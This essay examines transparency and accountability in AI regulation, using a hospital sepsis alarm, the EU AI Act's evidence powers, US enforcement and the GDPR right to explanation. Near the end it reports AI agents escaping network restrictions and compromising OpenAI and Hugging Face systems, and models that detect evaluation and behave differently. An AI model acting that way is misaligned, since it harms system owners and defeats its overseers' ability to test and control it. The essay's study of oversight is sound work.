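# Transparency and Accountability in AI Governance: What Regulators Must Understand and Who Answers for Decisions in Criminal Justice and Healthcare

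## What do transparency and accountability mean for AI?

Transparency and accountability are two principles of AI governance, the laws, standards and institutional habits that societies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Transparency means making information about an AI system available to those who need it: that it is in use, how its makers built it, how well it performs, and how it reached a given output. Accountability means that one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, and the other can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Most published sets of AI principles include both.

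Transparency and accountability matter most in fields like criminal justice and healthcare, where AI systems now inform decisions about jail, arrest, diagnosis and the payment of medical bills. Two organisations are usually involved. The developer (called the "provider" in EU law) builds and supplies the system. The deployer, such as a court, police force, hospital or insurer, uses it in its own work. The person the decision is about may never have heard of the developer.

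### A silent alarm

Sepsis, the body's runaway response to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, offers a model designed to predict it. Every fifteen minutes, the model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold set by the hospital. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025.

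A patient could come into an emergency department with an infection and die of sepsis without any alert sounding. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the model through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, and their results suggest several quite different reasons why no alert might sound.

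Epic's sepsis model may not have produced a usable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count has come back yet, and between 9.8 and 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, fell within that period. Or the score may have been below the alert threshold. To catch 60 per cent of the remaining cases, the threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A Michigan hospital that used Emory's threshold would have missed more than the 40 per cent of cases missed at 14. Or the hospital may have muted the alert. At the thresholds that caught 60 per cent of cases, between 74 and 87 per cent of flagged patients did not have sepsis, and Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to spare staff. Under the eight-hour mute they simulated, if a nurse takes an early alert to be false, no other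 alert follows until the eight hours are up.

Each answer points to different people, and the patient's family cannot see what any of them did. Epic's staff wrote the first-hour advice. The hospital's managers set the alert threshold and chose the muting. They also run the laboratory, so they affect how quickly blood counts come back. The score came from Epic's model, which had been tuned on the hospital's own past patients, so even the division between developer and deployer is a little blurred.

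### Four things to be transparent about

People who call for transparency about such an alarm may want any of four things.

The simplest thing to disclose is that the system exists and is in use. The family needs to know this before it can ask anything else, and a regulator needs to know it to decide where to look.

Transparency also covers a model's design and data: what kind of model it is, what inputs it uses, what outcome it learned to predict, and which patients it learned from. This matters mostly to regulators and deployers, who can sometimes spot a flaw before it harms any patient. The first version of Epic's model included antibiotics among its inputs, which Wong and colleagues list as a possible reason for its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alarm that relies on the order comes too late to alert the doctor.

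A hospital needs to know the alarm's measured performance before installing it and again afterwards, and a regulator needs the same information to compare products. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version. Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92, so the developer's figures held up in this case. But the result depends heavily on how predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 test of the same model, reported an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay and 0.62 when every prediction counted separately, with roughly 24 false alerts for each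 true one.

Definitions matter as much as the unit of counting. Researchers at Michigan had earlier found the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction tool less accurate than Epic reported. One of them explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides disagreed about when sepsis begins, which Epic had defined from billing codes. A hospital learns little from an AUC without the definition and the unit of counting.

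Finally, transparency can mean giving the reasons for a particular output. A doctor wants them to decide whether to act on it, and a patient wants them to contest a decision. Whether current explanation methods give the true reasons is a separate and difficult question. If an alarm didn't sound, nobody has an output to explain unless the software stored the scores that fell below the alarm threshold.

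### Accountability as a relation

All of this information could be on a public website without anybody having to answer for the patient's death. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the institutions of the European Union, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed it to a social relation with seven parts: (1) there is an actor and a forum, (2) the actor is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct, (5) the forum can pose questions, (6) it can pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences. The forum has to be a particular person or body, such as a court, an audit office, a parliament, a superior or a journalist.

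This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that voluntarily publishes a safety report does not meet it, because the company has no obligation to report and nobody in particular can question it. A public consultation before a hospital buys an alarm may be valuable, but it is participation. Accountability concerns past conduct, although actors who expect to be questioned often improve their conduct in advance. Some scholars would drop the last part of the definition, the possibility of consequences, and count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens keeps it with good reason, because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from providing information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone, are often very effective at getting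 redress.

Bovens counts at least five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. After a death from sepsis, a civil court might hear the family's claim while a medical board examines the doctor and a regulator inspects the hospital. Each forum asks for different information and applies different criteria, so one may clear a person whom another condemns, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

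Its mirror image is the problem of many hands, in which an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, illustrates it with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in 1996 after a software fault, causing direct losses of about $370 million. The inquiry spread responsibility across programmers, designers, testers and managers, any of whom might have caught the fault, and no individual or team answered for it directly. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to proceed. It can hold the organisation to account as a whole. It can call the person at the top, who then deals with those below. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, though he thinks this is rarely fair. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, as medical tribunals do. All four suit cases where everyone involved belongs to one organisation, but the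 people behind the sepsis alarm belong to at least two, which have a contract between them and no common superior.

People also use "accountable" as a compliment, which confuses its meaning. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a standard for praising or criticising conduct, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can call an actor to account. A company can sincerely claim the virtue without being bound by any mechanism. Even where a mechanism exists, it may make the actor answerable to the wrong people. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) gives the example of the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorise it but badly to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a developer could answer fully to the hospital under its contract but not at all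 to the patient.

### Cause, role, blame and liability

"Responsible" is even more ambiguous. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* quotes in part. The captain insists that winter storms were responsible for the loss of his ship, meaning that they caused it. A criminal court convicts him of negligence, and a civil court holds him liable for the lives and property lost. He is also morally responsible for the deaths. Throughout, he had the responsibilities of a captain, meaning the duties of that role.

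In the hospital too, someone can be responsible in one of the four senses but not in the others. A slow laboratory may have kept the alarm from sounding although nobody there did anything wrong. The nurse has the duties of a nurse whether or not an alarm sounds. Moral blame requires more, such as a manager who knew that the alarm threshold was too high and left it there. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and the law can place it on an employer who did nothing blameworthy. Accountability is the duty to give an account to a forum, which then has to sort out cause, role, blame and liability, among other things.

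Lechterman reports that some philosophers think a person must be responsible for something before they can be accountable for it. Helen Nissenbaum, who writes on the ethics of technology, holds that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. Kroll wants whoever answers for an outcome to have caused it or be culpable for it, and warns about scapegoating, because people often blame accidents with autonomous systems on "human error" when the human had little real control. Nissenbaum's view seems more workable at the start of an inquiry, when nobody yet knows the cause, but Kroll's condition matters a great deal once someone has to face consequences.

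Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose argument Lechterman summarises, think the AI system itself can also be held accountable, because people can modify or delete a system that does wrong. Deletion may well be sensible, but it does not compensate the family or give them an explanation from anyone with a duty to provide one.

### Information and forums need each other

Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because making information public does not guarantee scrutiny by a specific forum. For example, the findings of Wong and colleagues are public, but a hospital manager who reads them and never checks the local setting faces no consequence unless a court, a regulator or a governing board can ask why.

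Publication alone may sometimes change behaviour. Bovens mentions the Dutch and British school inspectors who put their reports online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. But those reports came from an inspectorate, and parents could at least compare schools, whereas a patient in an ambulance does not compare sepsis alarms.

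Accountability also depends on transparency. Hundreds of hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model before anyone had published an outside test of it across several health systems, and Wong and colleagues cite an online meeting with two people from Epic as the source for the developer's own figures. A court deciding in those years whether a hospital was reasonable to rely on the model's alarm would have had little independent evidence. Kroll points out that giving an account of a system requires records of how people built it and how it ran, and that someone has to decide to keep those records before anything goes wrong.

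### What governments have agreed on

Governments, companies and research bodies have repeatedly written transparency and accountability into AI guidelines. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a review of 200 such documents, describes a 2019 review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena as one of the first attempts to find out whether such guidelines agreed. The 2019 review covered 84 guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle, and responsibility or accountability in 60. There was much less agreement on the details. Few guidelines defined responsibility or accountability, and the parties named as answerable ranged from developers and designers to whole industries. These counts are better evidence of the terms guidelines used in the late 2010s than of the law today.

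The most influential text still in force is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. By its 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed its principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The *Recommendation* lists four purposes for transparency: to give people a general understanding of a system's capabilities and limitations, to make them aware that they are dealing with AI, to help those affected by an output understand it, and to enable them to challenge it. Only the third is qualified by the phrase "where feasible and useful".

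Under the OECD Recommendation, which is not legally binding, "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems". AI actors are all those who play an active part in a system's life, including developers and deployers, and each is accountable according to its role, the context and the state of the art. In Bovens's terms, the quoted sentence identifies an actor and a standard but no forum or consequence. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* explains the OECD's choice of word by distinguishing accountability from liability, which concerns adverse legal implications, and from responsibility, which can mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome. The OECD uses accountability to mean an expectation that organisations will make their systems work properly and be able to demonstrate it. The 2024 revision moved the call for traceable datasets, processes and decisions into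 the accountability principle, which fits Kroll's point about records.

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics has wider support. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. It is also more definite about who answers for decisions. Responsibility for a decision based on an AI system must always lead back to a person or an existing legal entity, and states should not give AI systems legal personality. The Recommendation also contains the beginnings of a forum, since people can ask a designated member of staff to review and correct a decision that affects their rights.

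### When the stakes are high

Both texts cover every use of AI, including film recommendations. Criminal justice and healthcare have all three features that make a field high-stakes.

One is severe or irreversible harm, such as a month in jail before trial or a limb lost to sepsis. UNESCO wants a human to make the final determination when a decision is hard to reverse or concerns life and death.

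Defendants and patients also have little power to refuse these systems. A defendant does not choose the court's risk score, and a patient with a high fever is in no position to ask about alert settings. Lechterman counts market forces among the mechanisms that discipline AI developers, and they work tolerably well where a dissatisfied customer can leave. They are weaker here because the customer is the court or hospital, and the person who bears the error cannot leave.

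The remaining feature is authority. A judge, a police officer or a doctor acts on other people with the backing of the state or a profession, and a score they adopt gains some of that authority. None of this depends on how technically sophisticated the system is. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, which ran in hundreds of hospitals, was a logistic regression, a statistical method decades older than modern AI.

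## What must a regulator understand in order to intervene?

Regulators need to know different things about an AI system depending on how they plan to intervene. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU law of that name, gives as one reason for the law that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. That is a serious problem for the person the decision concerns, but less so for an official deciding whether a faulty product should stay in use. Thalidomide, a sedative, came off the market in West Germany and Britain in 1961 because women who had taken it were bearing children with malformed limbs. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it causes the damage until 2010.

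### From asking to fining

A regulator's mildest form of intervention is asking questions. To do this, it needs to know that the system exists, who supplies it and who uses it, and its staff must know enough to recognise an evasive answer. Inspection requires slightly more knowledge, because inspectors must also know which records to look for and who keeps them.

A repair order demands much more of the regulator if it specifies the repair. The regulator can avoid some of that work by ordering a result (the alarm must catch as many patients as the developer claims) and leaving the method to the developer. But then it needs a way to test the result independently of the developer.

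To suspend a system, a regulator needs evidence that the system is likely to do harm and some idea of what people will do without it. EU law distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which takes back what customers already have. A recall mostly requires knowing who has the system. For example, nobody can recall version 3.1 of an alarm without a list of the hospitals that run it. A fine requires proof that a particular party broke a particular duty. This may require no knowledge of the model, as when a developer ignores an order to hand over documents.

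The severity of a measure is a poor guide to how much technical knowledge it requires. A regulator can suspend a system based on a count of the patients it missed, while a small software correction may require weeks of diagnosis.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What a regulator can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: design files, instructions, test reports | Intended use, version, claimed accuracy, known limits, names of suppliers | Whether the installed system matches the file | Ask better questions; plan a recall; fine a developer for missing or false documents |
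| Event logs | Which inputs arrived, what score followed, whether and when an alert went out; with patient or court records added, how often the system was right | What people did with the output; why the model gave that score | Suspend; trace a fault to a version, an input or a threshold |
| Testing from outside | How the system responds to chosen inputs, including cases too rare to appear in the logs | Behaviour on inputs nobody tried; often the cause of a failure | Check a claim; suspend; confirm that a repair worked |
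| Access to internals: code, learned parameters, training data | Which inputs the model relies on; weaknesses that ordinary tests miss; the effect of changing one part | How people use the system at work; for large models, much of the reasoning | Order a specific change to the model; investigate a model that may behave differently under test |

Logs come in several kinds. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, starts with inference logs, which record each run of a system and help find the inputs behind a bad output or notice that performance is drifting. Records of training experiments and numbered versions of the data can be used to trace the finished model back to what it learned from. A hospital will often hold the inference logs while the developer holds the training records.

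Neither kind shows much about people. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough when humans and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. A log may show that an alarm sounded at 3.10 but not that a nurse assumed a colleague had answered it.

### An alarm that misses 55 patients

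Suppose a developer advertises that its alarm catches 80 per cent of patients whose condition deteriorates on the ward. A regulator obtains the alarm's logs for 2,000 admissions to one hospital and matches them with the patients' records. A hundred patients deteriorated, and the alarm caught 45 of them.

Chance cannot explain the gap. If the alarm caught 80 per cent of cases, the number caught in a group of a hundred would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so 45 is almost nine standard deviations below the expected 80. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this hospital's true rate runs from about 36 to 55 per cent. The regulator should still check that it is counting the same way the developer did. Epic and its critics at Michigan disagreed about when sepsis begins, and "deterioration" is vaguer than sepsis. The count also depends on how long before the event an alert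 has to sound to qualify as a catch. The rest of this example assumes that the definitions match.

The regulator now has grounds to suspend the alarm, even though it knows nothing about how the alarm works. Whether it should do so is less clear. If nurses rely on the alarm, some of the 45 patients it caught would have gone unnoticed without it. If nurses would have spotted most of them anyway, and have dropped some of their own checks because of the alarm, the ward may be safer without it. Only someone who knows the ward can judge that. The regulator needs less knowledge to issue a milder order requiring the developer to correct the 80 per cent claim and warn every hospital that relied on it.

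The regulator has to find the cause before it can order the right repair. The hospital may be running an old version, in which case the developer's test results apply to a different product and an update may be enough. Blood results may be reaching the alarm late or not at all because of a faulty connection between two computer systems, which retraining the model would not fix. The hospital may have set the threshold too high. Lowering it would catch more patients but also cause more false alerts among the 1,900 who did not deteriorate. If the new setting flagged another 10 per cent of them, staff would have 190 more patients to check. Or the model may have learned from patients unlike these, in which case the developer has to retrain it or tell such hospitals not to use it.

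Suppose the logs show that the alarm scored 35 of the 55 missed patients without their blood results, although the laboratory had finished the tests. The regulator can have the same version run again with the results included. If 30 of the 35 now cross the threshold, the rate rises to 75 in 100, close enough to 80 that chance could explain the remaining gap. The regulator can then order the hospital and its software suppliers to repair the data feed. It does not need to look inside the model to do this, though it might have needed to if the missed patients had complete data and low scores.

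### Does the regulator have to see the model?

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues, makes the general case for such indirect methods. It argues that seeing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its user legally accountable. Even experts find code hard to interpret, its behaviour depends on the data it receives, and an agency could publish one program and run another.

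One proposal would have an agency prove that it followed a fixed rule. Before deciding any cases, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the rule from outsiders but lets them detect any later change to it. With each decision, the agency supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the committed rule, applied to this person's data, gave this result. Anyone can check the proof without learning the rule, and a court with the authority to do so could still inspect the rule itself.

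For the hospital alarm, this would settle which version and threshold produced each score, which a developer and a hospital might otherwise dispute for months. It would not show that the rule works well, because an alarm can apply its rule consistently and still miss more than half of the patients it should flag. Kroll and colleagues also want designers to build in proofs of other properties, such as non-discrimination, but somebody must first define each property precisely.

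Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access means that auditors can only send inputs to a model and see the outputs. They cannot try every input, so they may miss serious failures, and the failures they do find give little guidance on how to fix the model. With access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, auditors can search much more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, examine its internal workings, and retrain it slightly to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Developers object that this would expose trade secrets. In response, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work on the developer's premises or through secure connections,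 under legal duties of confidentiality.

The two articles mostly address different problems. Kroll and colleagues ask whether an agency properly applied a rule to identifiable people. Casper and colleagues consider large models whose makers do not know everything the models can do. The alarm has a limited set of inputs and a patient record against which to check each score, so a regulator can learn much from logs and reruns. A general chatbot that doctors can ask anything has no such list of cases, and Casper and colleagues seem right that outside testing cannot justify declaring it safe. Such testing can still justify suspending the chatbot, because a few well-documented failures may be enough.

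### The chain of evidence in the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives regulators several kinds of access, some more intrusive than others. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which face extra rules because of how they are used. These include many systems in medicine, policing and the courts.

The chain starts with technical documentation, which the developer must prepare before the system goes on the market. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, it must state the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and describe how the system interacts with other hardware and software. Those entries are directly relevant to two of the possible faults in the alarm, an old version and a broken data feed. The European Commission's *Article 11* lets the developer of a medical device that contains AI put everything the AI Act and device law require into a single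 file.

High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the developer monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the logs could be deleted before a patient's family complains a year later.

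*Article 13* requires the instructions for use that deployers receive to be complete, correct and comprehensible, and to include the accuracy the developer measured and the metric it used. This helps regulators because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If the developer states 80 per cent in the instructions, the regulator can judge the product against that figure. Separate articles cover human oversight and the individual's right to an explanation.

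According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, developers must give national authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. Authorities can get the source code only if they show that they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and checks based on the data and documents have failed to settle the matter. In effect, they try Kroll's approach first and may move towards Casper's if that fails. Even the code may not be enough, because it describes how a trained model learns and calculates, while most of what the model has learned is in the weights, which Article 74 does not mention.

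For medical devices, the authority is normally the body that already supervises the device market. For systems used by police and courts, it is a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, and it may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity.

An authority with sufficient reason to believe that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the authority finds a breach, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* requires it to order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. That leaves little time for the kind of diagnosis the alarm needed, though the authority can do some of it beforehand. If the company does not act, the authority must restrict or remove the system itself. The other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

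The European Commission's *Article 82* also allows an authority to require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. A regulator who could prove that the 55 patients were missed, but not that the developer had broken any rule, could therefore still intervene. Fines, however, require a breach. For most of the duties described here, they can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower maximums for small and mid-sized companies.

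The European Commission's AI Office regulates general-purpose models, the large models that companies adapt to many tasks. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model itself when the information it has requested is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate EU-wide risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what it may request, including the weights, the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would let the developer monitor the evaluators. This access is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted.

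Under the same regulation, an emergency stop may need little proof. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the European Commission can keep a general-purpose model off the market on a prima facie finding, one that looks sound on first examination, before it opens formal proceedings. It does not expect to do so often. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical dialogue with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves fines and recalls for cases where dialogue is not enough. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

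### Evidence in several hands

A hospital alarm may run on a general-purpose model. The hospital then has the patient records and the logs, a second company runs the data feed, the alarm's developer has the technical file, and a fourth organisation has the model's weights. Bovens's problem of many hands then extends to the evidence, because each organisation can truthfully tell the regulator that the missing piece is somewhere else.

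The AI Act tries to solve this by contract. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's developer what information and technical access it will provide. An amending law of July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, adds detail on what the original developer of a system must do when another company turns it into a high-risk one. The original developer must provide adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Authorities can now fine companies that breach either duty.

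Some gaps remain. The original developer owes none of this if it has clearly told customers not to turn its system into a high-risk one, and careful developers will presumably put that in their terms of sale. Suppliers of free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, are also exempt from the written agreement.

A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about an underlying general-purpose model can turn to the AI Office. The text in SpringLex (2024), an online edition of the Act, gives the office 30 days to supply the information. The office decides what is relevant, although the national authority knows the case. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, and *Article 77* lets them ask it to organise technical tests.

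When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the July 2026 law gives one regulator, the AI Office, access to most of the evidence. The Office can enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff, order explanations of the system and require the company to preserve data. But the law leaves medical devices and AI for the administration of justice with national authorities, so the evidence is most likely to stay divided in hospitals and courts.

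### The delay, and the missing standards

In December 2026 the duties to document, log and instruct were law but did not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, had postponed them. For the uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including those in policing and the courts, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

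Accounts of the regulation give different adoption dates because it passed in stages. The European Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on 29 June. The official record, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives 8 July as the date of signature, which is also the date in its full title. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later.

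The procedure for dealing with risky systems kept its original date of 2 August 2026. Since then, national authorities have had the power to act against a dangerous system, even though the Act does not yet require anyone to keep the documents and logs that would reveal the danger. Medical-device law already requires its own technical files, so the gap is probably wider in policing and the courts.

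A high-risk system that is on the market before the Act's requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. If even one unit is sold in time, the exemption also applies to later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital, however, could in principle buy an unchanged alarm after that date without the Act's documentation or logs.

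The legislators' main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. These standards turn a general duty into something a laboratory can test, and authorities presume that a developer who meets them complies with the law. Without them, a developer and a regulator can defend different ideas of what "appropriate" accuracy means for a hospital alarm. According to the recitals in the text from the Future of Life Institute, member states were also slow to set up their authorities, and keeping to the original timetable would have raised costs without justification.

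Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only given itself more time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause, which is fair, since the bans on certain practices and the rules for general-purpose models continue to apply.

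The legislators have a good point about standards, because without an agreed test, inspectors in different countries would have interpreted the same duty in conflicting ways. But the extra twelve or sixteen months help only if the standards are ready by then, and the amendment does not make the new dates depend on them. Meanwhile, the delay could hurt defendants and patients who need a log that nobody was required to keep.

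### The American route

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer-protection agency, relies on an older power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

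A deception case suits a regulator with limited technical knowledge. The regulator has to compare what a company told its customers with what was true, and the company's own documents often show the difference. If an alarm developer's brochure promised 80 per cent but its internal tests found 45, the regulator could bring a case without examining the model. This approach is of little use when the company promised nothing. The FTC would then have to prove unfairness, which means a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

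The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and in December the administration set dates for carrying it out. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may begin a month before anyone has settled the standards they will audit against. Europe has had a similar problem with standards on a larger scale.

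The accord also leaves the auditors' power unclear. In Bovens's terms, an auditor hired by the company can ask questions and pass judgement, but someone else has to impose the consequences. If a company publicly promised an independent audit and then ignored the findings, the FTC might have a deception case. That case would punish the company for breaking its promise, but wouldn't necessarily stop the model.

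### When checking takes longer than building

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, make the same complaint about the most advanced AI developers generally: independent evaluators can look and warn, but they cannot stop anything. They also think developers are building systems faster than anyone can check them, and they want each developer to publish how long it takes to build its systems and how long it takes to check them.

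The main example is an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions during internal training and security tests, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit about two months later, in July. An outside regulator with the same evidence would hardly have been quicker.

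Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the difficulty of understanding AI systems changes in kind as they become more capable. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in sentencing, is opaque because its owner treats the method as a trade secret, and a court could order its disclosure. Some recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and Rost thinks that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. If that is right, the AI Office's new right to employee-level access will achieve less than its length suggests. Rost was the only rater of the six oversight arrangements studied and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The arrangements for the most capable systems are also among the newest and weakest, so the sample cannot show whether oversight is difficult because the systems are capable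 or because the institutions are immature.

Regulators will probably still be able to stop an AI system when they can no longer diagnose what is wrong with it. However sophisticated a hospital alarm becomes, the hospital can still count the patients who deteriorated, because that count comes from patient records, not from the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level set in advance so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A regulator could similarly set a catch rate below which a hospital must switch its alarm off, and require the hospital to practise working without it.

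Such a rule works when failures are frequent enough to count, appear soon, and leave a record that the system cannot influence. Sepsis alarms meet those conditions fairly well. A general-purpose model may not, if its worst failure is rare and the model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

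## Can an AI system's output be explained, and is the explanation true?

People who contest a decision made with an AI system usually have to contest the reasons for it, so they need more information than a regulator needs to suspend the system. European law gives some people a right to those reasons. Its leading cases concern credit scores, which resemble the scores that courts and hospitals use because one company turns facts about a person into a number and another organisation acts on it.

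### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. According to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it showed her indicated very good credit. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her a proper explanation. The agency objected that this would expose a trade secret. It lost in court in 2019 but still told her nothing more.

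The case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

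Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of their own case. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that it does not, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, and recitals are not legally binding. The CJEU later used the same recital to interpret Article 15 and found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it gave.

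The explanation has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A plausible general account of how such scores work is not enough, and Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the score it showed CK and the one behind the refusal. A complex formula or a description of every step is also insufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible, but a company must still provide an explanation even if its system is complex.

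An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores produced under the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the answer. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. That simpler explanation is easier to understand but harder to verify, because CK would have to trust the company's account.

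The ruling on trade secrets partly fills this gap. A company that claims its explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person sees. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow it. A judge can therefore compare the company's explanation with the real formula, even if CK never sees it. The defendant in the American sentencing case *Loomis* got less than this from his dispute over secrecy.

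### Who has to explain

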